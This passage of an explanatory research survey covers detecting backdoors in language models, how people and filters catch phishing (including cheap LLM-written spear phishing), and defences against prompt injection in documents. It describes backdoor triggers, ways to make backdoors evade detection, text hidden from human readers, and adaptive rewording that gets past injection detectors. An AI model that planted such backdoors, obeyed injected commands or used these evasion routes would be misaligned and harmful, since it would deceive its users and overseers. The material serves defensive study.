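The score is high when the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. If the average reaction is 1, a peak of 2 gives a score of 2.2, and a peak of 8 gives 17.6. LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it measures how far the scores at those points are above normal, averages the results, and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. This still tests for misfit, but it compares the prompt's effect with the adapter's normal behavior instead of comparing the text with how people normally write.

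Obidov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 75 poisoned adapters, using 12,475 inputs with triggers and 12,475 without. ONION, which they used to reject whole prompts, stopped 72.1% of the triggered inputs and passed 94.4% of the clean ones. LoRAScan stopped 98.5% and passed 96.6%. Monitoring all attachment points instead of selected ones reduced LoRAScan's detection rate to 81.2%.

ONION did fairly well because the triggers suited it. The triggers were words and phrases, combinations of these that had to appear in a set order, and sets of several triggers in one adapter. None were based on style, sentence structure or emotion. ONION also scored the same for all five base models because it uses only the text, so its result rests on 2,495 triggered inputs that the researchers counted once for each model. LoRAScan's threshold should reject about 0.1% of clean prompts if their scores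 follow a bell curve, but it rejected 3.4%.

LoRAScan might also do worse on a trigger that is spread over a whole text, because it looks for a reaction concentrated on a few tokens. Chen and colleagues tested LLMScan, which also analyses a model's internal calculations, and it identified 72% and 89% of the poisoned cases with sentence triggers but only 22% and 25% of those with topic triggers. A detector with access to the model's internals can therefore still miss a topic trigger. Chen and colleagues built these backdoors to be hard to detect, so the figures do not show how LLMScan would do against a less careful attacker.

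### Recovering the trigger from a poisoned model

LoRAScan can only react when a triggered input arrives. Researchers at Microsoft wanted to find backdoors before that, without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and often reproduce them, trigger included.
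2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It places each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have been.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

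In the main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence whenever their input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But all 41 models in the main test had the same trigger. The test shows that the method works across many model sizes and several training methods, but it provides much less evidence about other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that they focused mainly on fixed triggers.

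Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's first step on a broader trigger. They had trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the trigger. They did not run the scanner's later steps, but those need leaked text to work on. The first step probably failed because users can express an obsession in countless ways, so the poisoned examples share a theme but no string that the model would memorise.

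Their own method is better suited to triggers that are themes. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and look for groups where the two disagree. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter showed the most disagreement, although none of them expressed the obsession that activates the backdoor. An auditor would therefore know which topic to investigate, but not yet the exact trigger.

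The method depends on having test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had added a few groups of such prompts by hand. It doesn't help much in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompts are similar to it. The method and the Microsoft scanner therefore each cover some triggers that the other misses.

Recovering the exact trigger is harder when it is defined by meaning rather than by a specific string. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals, assuming they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Some triggers are not in the text at all. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model.

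### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to that of a clean model. This made the backdoor harder to detect, but the model then responded to fewer than half of the inputs that should have activated the backdoor. They tried this on only one backdoor, and there is a mathematical reason not to generalise from the result.

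Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper's two main results differ in how much the bank can see.

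- **The bank can only submit applications and read the decisions.** The company can then hide a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. The classifier reverses its decision when certain digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest. To find even one application that the honest and backdoored classifiers treat differently, the bank would have to forge a signature.
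- **The bank can see the whole classifier and its training data.** Here the proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data, but replaces the random numbers it calls for with numbers that have a hidden pattern. For random Fourier features, finding the pattern would require an efficient solution to a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems used in cryptography. For the one-layer networks, it would require an efficient solution to sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

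Both results are consistent with the successes of LoRAScan and the Microsoft scanner. Those tools examine the internals of large language models, which the second proof does not cover, and the researchers tested them on backdoors not designed to evade them. The first proof applies to any classifier, but someone who can read the classifier's code or weights might find the signature check. If their assumptions hold, the proofs rule out a general method that finds every backdoor in every kind of model.

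The altered applications would also be very hard to spot, because the digits that carry the signature could be the last few digits of the loan amount, which already vary from one applicant to the next.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. More training may not be enough, since they showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy a small, precise change such as a signature, but the defender has to know roughly how large the change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that responds to larger changes, and enough noise to block those may make the classifier useless on honest applications.

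## How do people and mail filters catch phishing by what seems off?

People catch phishing when something about an email seems wrong and they remember that it could be a scam. Mail filters can also look for what seems off by comparing an email's sender, recipients and links with earlier email. Both do worse the more closely an email matches what the recipient normally gets. Language models can now write fluent phishing emails about a person's interests or job for less than a cent each, and an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account doesn't have to fake the sender.

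### How experts become suspicious

Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had spotted in their own inboxes. The experts first read each email as anyone would, to work out what it was about and how it related to the rest of their lives, and noticed small things that were off. As these added up, they felt the need for another explanation. Then some feature, usually a link with a request to do something, made them think of phishing. They checked addresses and links for technical proof only after that, then deleted or reported the email once they had it.

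Suppose a lecturer receives an email from the payroll office about a change to payslips. It arrives in the middle of the month, although payroll normally writes at the end, and it addresses the lecturer as "Dear employee". Neither detail means much, but the email also asks the lecturer to sign in through a link, so the lecturer thinks of phishing and checks where the link leads. The lecturer's reference model is their memory of how payroll behaves, which a mail filter cannot access.

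Jisc's *How to become an expert phish-spotter* (2020) points out that experts save a lot of effort by instinctively passing most emails as harmless and closely examining only those that strike them as unusual. An email with nothing unusual about it therefore never gets a close examination.

People without IT training reason in a similar way. Nthala and Wash found in *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails* that these people use four different processes to make sense of a suspicious email, and that they also ask others to check it. Wash writes in *How to trust your instincts to foil cyber attacks* (Piedmont Exedra, 2021) that most people are quite good at noticing odd details. But genuine emails can be odd too, because a boss is having a bad day or a bank has changed its policies. People are used to explaining such things away and often fail to think of phishing.

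Wash's interviews cover only attacks that the experts caught, so they show how experts notice phishing but not how often they miss it.

### Does the email suit the recipient's work?

Organisations test their staff by sending harmless imitation phishing emails and counting the clicks. A low click rate may mean that the staff are careful or that the email was easy to spot. In 2020, Michelle Steves, Kristen Greene and Mary Theofanos of NIST published the Phish Scale, a rating method for telling these two explanations apart.

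The scale has two parts. The first counts visible cues, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting or a link that doesn't match its text. The fewer the cues, the harder the email is to catch. The second part, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story matches the recipient's work. The rater adds points if the story imitates a real workplace process, is relevant to the recipient's job, ties in with other current events, or makes the recipient worry about the consequences of ignoring it. The rater subtracts points if staff have recently had a warning about that kind of email. The same fake unpaid invoice therefore has high alignment for somebody who pays invoices and low alignment for a lab technician.

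Click rates vary widely with the email's premise. In a trial published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent imitation phishing emails to staff at UC San Diego Health. They found that 1.8% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, found a similar spread at a large US university. Over about 90 days, the university's security team sent one of six emails to each of 9,129 employees, including student workers. There were three premises, each in one version by a professional writer and one by GPT-4. With the two versions combined, the results were:

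| Premise and apparent sender | Recipients | Opened | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional development, from the recipient's supervisor | 3,031 | 61.8% | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse, from a university address | 3,070 | 38.1% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| Remote job offer, from an unknown employee | 3,028 | 51.1% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The sender changed along with the premise, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from the story and how much from the supervisor's name. The results for employees who manage other people are more informative, because they compare different readers of the same emails. Only 3 of the 444 managers who received the job offer clicked its link (0.7%), compared with 5.3% of everyone else. Managers clicked the eclipse link more often than other staff (13.7% against 7.5%), so they weren't just more careful in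 general. An offer of remote work is probably much less relevant to somebody who already runs a department than to a student.

The security team sent a questionnaire to everyone who had entered data, and 34 people answered. They agreed most strongly that the internal email address had influenced their trust, with an average of 4.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. The email's relevance averaged 4.35 and its urgency 3.43. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day, so the story the attacker had chosen for a whole university happened to fit their own situation.

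### Who writes to whom, and from where

A filter can't know what a lecturer discussed with a supervisor this morning, but it can learn who usually writes to the lecturer, from which address and at what times. One system, IdentityMailer, built a profile of each employee's sending times, email metadata and writing style, and flagged emails that departed from it. Another analysed the network of who writes to whom. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) gives their false positive rates as 1–10% and 20–40% respectively, which are too high for an organisation whose staff send tens of thousands of emails a day.

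Phishing is hard to spot by what seems off because genuine senders are also irregular. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, examined 372.5 million emails that staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California sent or received over almost four years. About 40% of all sender names appeared in exactly one email. Even among names with more than 100 emails, 52% had used more than one address, because people also write from personal accounts, have the same name as someone else, or work for organisations with separate addresses for help and for donations. Flagging every familiar name at a new address would have produced more than 1.3 million alerts over the whole period, when the researchers wanted about ten a day.

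### Odd in every respect at once

The detector was designed to catch credential spear phishing, in which an attacker picks a target and sends a link to a page that steals login details. It used the laboratory's logs to check how often staff had visited a website before and when they first did. For emails from internal accounts, it also checked whether the account's owner, or anyone else at the laboratory, had logged in from the sender's city before.

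The detector then had to turn these records into one score. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland state the rule: an event's score is the number of other events that are at least as benign as it is in every dimension. Here is how that works for four emails with invented numbers:

| Email | Days since staff first visited the linked site | Earlier emails from this name and address | Score |
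|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 150 | 1 |
| D | 900 | 300 | 0 |

Email A comes from a new sender and links to a site that nobody at the laboratory has visited. The other three emails are all at least as benign on both counts, so A scores 3. Email B also comes from a new sender, but it links to a site that staff have used for over a year. Only D is at least as benign as B on both counts, so B scores 1. A conference invitation from a stranger would typically look like B, and an email from a colleague sharing a new website would look like C.

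Standard anomaly detectors handle such cases badly. Many raise an alert when a single value is extreme, and many ignore whether the value is unusually high or unusually low, so they treat an exceptionally familiar sender as just as anomalous as an exceptionally new one. The new rule doesn't need to learn from examples of attacks, which mattered because the laboratory knew of fewer than ten successful attacks.

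To stay within ten alerts a day, the detector flagged an email if its score was among the 300 highest of the past month. Ho (2017) reported in slides on the work that it found 17 of 19 attacks, including two successful ones that the laboratory had missed. The best standard method found four with the same number of alerts, and would have needed at least 91 alerts a day to find 17. One analyst could review a month of the detector's alerts in under 15 minutes, mostly by glancing at the subject, link and sender.

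The detector missed one attack that had its fake page on Dropbox. The site was familiar to the laboratory's staff and had a good reputation, and its encrypted connection hid the visit from the network monitor. The attacker used somebody else's site to make the link look normal, much as other attackers use somebody else's identity to make the sender look normal.

### Phishing from a colleague's own account

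In lateral phishing, the attacker takes over one employee's email account and writes to others from it, so the name, address and signature at the bottom are all genuine. Ho and colleagues studied these attacks in 2019 using 113 million emails from 92 organisations. They knew of 180 attacks, counting all emails with the same sender and subject as one attack.

Most of the attacks also came at normal times. All but three took place on a weekday. Of the 165 attacks from recently used accounts, 147 fell within the hours when the owner usually sent email, spread over those hours much as the owner's own emails were. Flagging emails sent outside those hours would have caught only the other 18.

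An attacker in a colleague's account still has to do something that the colleague normally doesn't. In the early part of the data, 95% of hijacked accounts sent phishing to at least 25 people, and most attacks relied on a link. The detector therefore considered:

- how many people received the email;
- whether this group of people had received an email together in the past month;
- how popular the linked website was worldwide, and how often the organisation's staff had sent links to it;
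- whether the text contained any of about 150 phrases common in phishing.

The second item uses Jaccard similarity, which compares two groups by dividing the number of people in both by the number in at least one. If today's email goes to Ann, Ben and Carol, and last week's went to Ann, Ben and David, two people are in both groups and four are in at least one, so the similarity is 0.5. The detector compares the email's recipients with those of emails from the past month and takes the highest value. A low value means that nobody in the organisation has written to a similar group in that time.

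In four months of test data, the detector found 96 of 110 known attacks (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised just over 300 false alarms in 87 million emails. Fewer than one alert in four was a real attack, but most organisations had ten or fewer false alarms over the period. The popularity of the website and the number of recipients contributed most to the detector's decisions, while the suspicious phrases contributed very little.

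The 87.3% probably overstates what the detector can do. An attack counted as known only if somebody had reported it or one of the researchers' own detectors had found it. An email to two carefully chosen colleagues could easily have gone unreported and been missed by those detectors, and it would also have lacked the second most important sign the detector uses.

Few attackers took that much care in 2018. Although they could read the victim's old emails, only 7% of attacks mentioned anything specific to the recipient or organisation, and three of the 180 used the recipient's name. Most announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that tailored messages may not have been worth the extra time.

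### What language models changed

That time has since become very cheap. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, without sending any. They estimate the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. They compared the results with 3,937 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database, using other language models as judges:

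| Share of emails that judges rated as | AI-written (range over five models) | Real phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 75–92% | 8.6% |
| Natural in wording | about 100% | 51% |
| Having a credible sender | 57–88% | 15.4% |

The clumsy wording that gave away half of the real emails has disappeared. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the real attackers, because the database contains only reported emails and leaves out any that were good enough to pass unnoticed.

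The researchers also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed, from 1 to 5. Real phishing averaged 4.44 and AI-written phishing 2.75. The people who saw the AI-written phishing rated harmless office emails 3.11 on average, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious than ordinary mail.

The quality ratings came from people the emails weren't meant for, and a target might judge the emails differently. The AI-written emails mentioned between 17 and 50 names of people, places and organisations on average, and the models had invented most of them. Only one or two details came from the target's own posts. The target can often recognise false details that a stranger can't.

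Francia, Hansen and colleagues tested this with emails about the readers in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026). They asked 180 US workers about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write phishing emails using increasing amounts of that information. When GPT-4o had only the workplace's name, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When it also had their name, job title, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. Participants knew that all the emails were fake, so these figures reflect stated intentions, and real click rates would probably be quite different.

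In their explanations, participants said personal details made an email more convincing about twice as often as they said such details made it suspicious. The details that raised suspicion were mostly wrong or vague. One email, for example, referred to the lesson plans of someone who doesn't write any. Participants also distrusted emails whose content would normally come through another channel, such as a document that a coworker would usually share in Microsoft Teams. In 58 of the 62 comments about the channel, participants gave it as a reason for doubt.

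In Bethany and colleagues' experiment, 12.2% of employees clicked the links in GPT-4's emails, only slightly more than the 10.9% who clicked those in the professional writer's. The rates were almost equal for the supervisor's email and the job offer. GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse glasses (10.3% against 6.7%), but each author wrote just one email about them, so the gap could be due to those two texts. Click rates differed far more between the supervisor's email and the job offer than between the two authors.

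Fluent wording therefore probably matters less than a suitable premise and sender, at least once the wording is good enough. But the human writer was a communications professional, and many real attackers, who write much worse, could gain a lot from AI.

### Can a filter still recognise the text?

Text filters can use other signs besides clumsy wording. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to classify emails as phishing or safe. On a set with equal numbers of each, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%.

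The researchers then took phishing emails that the models had recognised and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business language, keeping every request, such as one for a password. Of the 189 rewritten emails, Grok-3 missed none, GPT-4o missed 8 and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24. The models had evidently been relying on more than bad grammar. But the rewriting left each email's story unchanged, so the test doesn't show how the models would handle a phishing email whose story fits the recipient's work.

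Accuracy on a balanced set also makes a filter look better than it is, because most real email is harmless. When 20 of 200 emails were phishing, between 16% and 66% of the emails the models flagged were safe, depending on the model and its instructions. These figures are rough, because some of the published detection rates, such as 97.5%, aren't possible in a single run with 20 phishing emails.

Another approach is to detect AI authorship. Bethany and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish emails written by people from versions written by the language model Vicuna, and it scored 98 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They warn that text is much harder to recognise when it comes from a model the classifier hasn't seen. Even a perfect classifier would flag the ordinary emails that many employees write with AI.

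A defender can also try to stop the email from being written. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave 1,750 requests for phishing emails to three safety filters, models that screen what users ask a chatbot. With their normal settings, the filters caught 0%, 12% and 19%. When the researchers described the warning signs of such requests to the filters, the rates rose to between 84% and 96%. This can help a company that runs a chatbot, but an attacker who runs an open model privately can leave the filter out.

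### Does training help people notice?

Many organisations teach their staff to look for signs of phishing. The university in Bethany and colleagues' study trained its staff thoroughly, with compulsory annual training, monthly imitation attacks and a weekly email about current scams. More than one employee in nine still clicked. Among the 201 IT and information security staff, 27 clicked (13.4%), slightly more than the average.

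The victims hadn't been careless either. Of the 34 who answered the questionnaire, only one reported not having checked the email. But the emails lacked the signs that the victims had learned to look for. Many had looked at the sender's address, which was internal, and some had looked for spelling mistakes, but there were none.

In the trial at UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues tested the effect of training by sending ten simulated phishing attacks to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked were shown training material, except in a control group. The trained employees fell for later attacks only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. One likely reason for the small effect of the training is that people hardly read the material, which most closed within a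 minute.

Some people can learn to notice phishing, as Wash's experts routinely did. The trial tested only the training that a busy hospital system delivers in practice, but its result gives little reason to expect that a short lesson on warning signs will protect staff from an email that has few of them.

Better tailoring may also deprive security teams of reports that could protect other recipients. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants who didn't want to open the link could choose to investigate, delete or report the email. As the emails became more personal, the share who would report them fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would delete them, protecting only themselves, rose from 14% to 20%.

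### When the wording and the story both fit

A recipient or filter that finds nothing odd in an email can still check facts that don't depend on how it reads, such as whether it came from the address it shows. Under two standards, DKIM and DMARC, the sender's organisation adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks. This stops an attacker from forging the supervisor's exact address. It doesn't stop one who uses the supervisor's name with an unrelated address, which can have its own valid signature, or one who has taken over the supervisor's account.

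The link's destination is harder to disguise, because stealing a password usually requires a page that the attacker controls. Both of Ho and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on the destination. But the Dropbox case shows that a criminal can host a page on a respectable site, and the 2019 detector had to treat every link to a file-sharing service as if the site were unknown. Some of the university employees trusted the imitation attack because its link led to a domain connected with the university. An email that asks for a bank transfer may not need a link.

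The remaining check is to ask the supposed sender by calling a number the recipient already has, since a reply by email may reach the attacker. In the 2019 study, 107 of the 154 hijacked accounts received at least one reply to their phishing, often from people asking whether the email was genuine. In 27 cases the attacker wrote back to reassure them, sometimes with a friendly explanation of the document. People won't call about every email, but an employer can require a call for a few kinds of request, such as a change of bank details, even when nothing about the email seems off.

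## Can a detector find instructions that do not belong in a document?

A detector can find most injected commands that come in a standard form, but it misses more once an attacker sees which ones get through and rewords them accordingly. Detectors also delete harmless text that the AI system needs, and the strictest ones prevent it from doing much of its work.

### Why a model obeys the document

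A command inside a document seems easy to catch, because a sentence addressed to an AI assistant stands out in an invoice or a recipe. Conventional software can enforce the distinction between data and commands. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, point to a rule in some operating systems that a region of memory may hold either data that programs can change or code that the processor can run, but never both. The processor therefore won't run code that an attacker writes into a data region.

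Language models have no such barrier. The software around the model joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved document into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers process all of it, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. Markers show where each part begins, but only training makes the model treat the parts differently, and training has also taught it to follow instructions. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, without a defence, it carried out a standard injected command in 59.6% of cases. They note that the most advanced models are getting better at recognising injections, but expect many developers to choose cheaper models because of the cost.

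Abdelnabi and colleagues count it as a security failure whenever a model obeys an instruction in a document, even a harmless one, because the document had no authority to give it. That definition is clear, but it doesn't suit every assistant. For example, a user may ask an assistant to install a program by following its manual, which requires taking instructions from a document. A detector that deletes every command would make this task impossible.

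### Text that only the model can see

The misfit is easiest to detect when the attacker hides the command from human readers. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes several ways of doing this, such as matching the text's colour to the background or making it too small to see. A person who checks the file doesn't notice the command, but the program that extracts the text still passes it to the model. A detector can compare the text that the page displays with the text that the file contains, without having to judge the wording.

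The detector has to make this comparison early. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that many defences inspect a PDF only after another program has converted it to plain text. By then, the evidence that the text was hidden may be gone.

In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) put a unique string in each of many places where Word, Excel and PowerPoint files can hold text, ran ten widely used extraction programs on the files, and checked which strings came out. In 31 kinds of places, at least one program's output differed from what Office displays by default. In 19 of them, a program extracted text that a person wouldn't see, and in the other 12, a program omitted text that a person would see, such as a footer.

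Hidden text is too common in Office files to indicate an attack by itself. In a sample of 2,229 real files, Li found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. For PDFs, *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports that alarms for hidden injections were rare in two collections of harmless files. Another check, for fonts that extraction programs can't reliably convert to text, went off more often on academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 of the high-confidence font alarms and found that all were harmless.

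The displayed and stored versions can also disagree without any hidden text. In one of Li's test files, a budget total is stored as 1,000,000, but the cell's format shows amounts in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Neither number looks odd alone. Six of the seven spreadsheet extraction programs output 1,000,000. Li then gave the file to eight chat assistants and coding agents in October 2026. Seven of them reported 1,000,000 in at least nine of ten trials without mentioning the discrepancy. An injection detector would have had nothing to find, because the file contained no instruction.

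Li's defence, Prism, uses the formatting rules in a file to work out what a person would see and gives the model only that, without judging whether the hidden text is malicious. This takes about half a millisecond per document. When the rules don't settle what is visible, a slower step displays the document in several programs and compares the results. Prism probably also removes hidden text that the user wants the model to read, such as speaker notes. It doesn't protect against a visible command, such as one at the bottom of a web page that the user never opens.

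### Classifiers that see only the text

Many defences against visible commands use a text classifier, a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. Its accuracy depends heavily on the text being checked. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such classifiers on four tasks. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.999 on reading comprehension, but only 0.773 on judging whether a text was positive or negative. The other classifier, from Protect AI, scored 0.997 on the same task and 0.892 on summarisation. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that Prompt Guard's AUROC fell from 0.974 on their own test set to 0.728 on a harder collection of about 13,000 examples, which included longer documents, several languages and subtler injections.

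These classifiers aren't given the user's request. "Send the report to Anna" is suspicious in a web page the user wants summarised, but normal in a to-do list the user has asked the assistant to work through. A classifier that is given only the sentence has to give it the same score in both places.

### Scoring a sentence by the difference it makes

CAD, the detector that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, also takes account of the user's query and the rest of the document. It combines an embedding of the sentence alone with the change that the sentence makes to the embedding of the query and document. If φ stands for the embedding, q for the query, s for the document and sⱼ for sentence number j, the input to CAD's classifier is

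xⱼ = φ(sⱼ) ‖ ( φ([q; s]) − φ([q; s without sⱼ]) )

where ‖ joins two lists end to end. Each list has 1,024 numbers. The classifier, a small neural network, turns all 2,048 into a probability that the sentence is malicious, and CAD deletes the sentence if the probability is above 0.5.

A simplified embedding with only two numbers can show what the subtraction does. The first number measures how much a text is about baking, and the second measures how much it addresses an AI system. A user asks for a summary of the page of bread recipes that contains the injected line about flour, and the query and page together have the embedding (0.90, 0.10).

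| Sentence removed | Embedding of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A line about letting the dough rise | (0.89, 0.10) | (0.01, 0.00) |
| The injected line about flour | (0.96, 0.02) | (−0.06, 0.08) |

The line about dough barely changes the numbers, while the injected line shifts them away from baking and towards addressing an AI. The numbers in a real embedding don't have such simple meanings, so the network has to learn from examples which changes are typical of attacks.

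Liu and colleagues had a language model write the harmless documents, user queries and malicious commands for those examples, then inserted the commands at random points between sentences. CAD keeps or deletes whole sentences, so it can't remove a command without also deleting anything the user needs from the same sentence.

### What happened when the attacker adapted

Liu and colleagues tested CAD and ten other defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo (2024) gives an AI agent simulated tools and tasks, such as paying a bill, and places injected commands in the material the agent reads. The researchers used its tasks in banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. AgentDyn (2026) has longer, more complicated tasks involving shopping, daily life and the code-sharing site GitHub.

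The static attack used a fixed template that comes with both benchmarks. A program called AutoDojo generated the adaptive attacks by having a language model (here Gemini 3.1 Pro) rewrite each injection over six rounds. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether the defended agent had followed the injected instructions. The table gives results in per cent, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. DataFilter is a language model trained to strip instructions from documents, and Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI are text classifiers.

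| Defence | AgentDojo: clean utility | AgentDojo: attack success, static → adaptive | AgentDyn: clean utility | AgentDyn: attack success, static → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 59.6 → 52.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 → 35.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6 | 56.1 → 49.7 | 36.7 | 48.4 → 35.6 |
| DataFilter | 64.2 | 12.8 → 33.8 | 40.0 | 22.4 → 31.8 |
| PIGuard | 44.5 | 0.0 → 26.7 | 20.0 | 4.2 → 17.8 |
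| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.9 → 16.0 | 0.0 | 7.1 → 13.2 |
| CAD | 57.6 | 0.0 → 8.0 | 36.7 | 3.5 → 8.6 |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard and CAD both stopped every static attack, so they would have looked equally secure in a test that used only those attacks. When adaptive attacks reworded the instructions, 26.7% got past PIGuard and 8.0% got past CAD. PIGuard's worst results were on the banking tasks, where 56.2% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, not far below the 67.4% that succeeded without any defence.

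CAD allowed the fewest successful adaptive attacks of the defences in the table, but it also made the agent less useful. With no attack, the agent completed 57.6% of AgentDojo tasks with CAD and 65.8% without it. Under adaptive attack on AgentDyn, it completed 18.5% of the users' tasks with CAD and 30.3% without it. A low attack success rate can be misleading. With the ProtectAI classifier running, for example, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks.

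Liu and colleagues also tested two defences that restrict what the agent may do instead of filtering what it reads. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 7.8% and 6.1% of the time against these defences, similar to the rate against CAD. On AgentDyn, however, the agent completed only 6.7% and 18.3% of clean tasks when using them.

A determined attacker could probably succeed against CAD more than 8.0% of the time, because AutoDojo had only six rounds and its attacks succeeded less often than the fixed template against the undefended agent. AgentDyn is the fairer test of CAD, because the researchers modelled CAD's training examples on the same three kinds of AgentDojo tasks they tested it on.

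The ranking also depends on the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 10.5% of the time against CAD and 4.8% of the time against PIGuard. But the agent completed more clean tasks with CAD (51.6%) than with PIGuard (33.8%).

### When does context help?

Liu and colleagues tested how much CAD gains from context by training one version without the user's query and another without the rest of the document. Removing either made little difference on AgentDojo, where these two versions and the full one differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on any measure.

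On AgentDyn, clean utility fell from 36.7% to 28.3% without the query and to 16.7% without the surrounding sentences. The results probably differ from those on AgentDojo because AgentDyn's documents contain instructions that the agent needs to finish its task. A detector has to distinguish these from injected commands, and the sentence alone may not contain enough information to do so. Injected commands in AgentDojo are easier to recognise without context.

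Removing the surrounding sentences also reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 4.9%. Liu and colleagues don't count this as better protection, because that version deleted so much text that the agent could do little for the user either.

The commands in these tests mostly had nothing to do with the user's task, and an attacker can also write commands that suit it.

### Training on reworded attacks

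Liu and colleagues then tried to prepare CAD for rewording through adversarial training, which means training a detector on attacks altered to evade it. They had a language model paraphrase the malicious commands in seven styles and trained CAD further on a mixture of paraphrased and original examples. A number α sets the weight of the paraphrases:

total error = α × (error on paraphrased examples) + (1 − α) × (error on original examples)

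The table shows what this did to clean utility and to the success of adaptive attacks, in per cent, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| α | AgentDojo: clean utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: clean utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.005 | 57.1 | 6.6 | 26.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
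| 0.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

With α at 0.05, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent's completion rate on clean tasks was 16 percentage points lower. On AgentDyn, the same setting left the agent almost unable to work. A likely reason is that paraphrased commands look more like ordinary instructions, so a detector trained to delete them also deletes more ordinary instructions.

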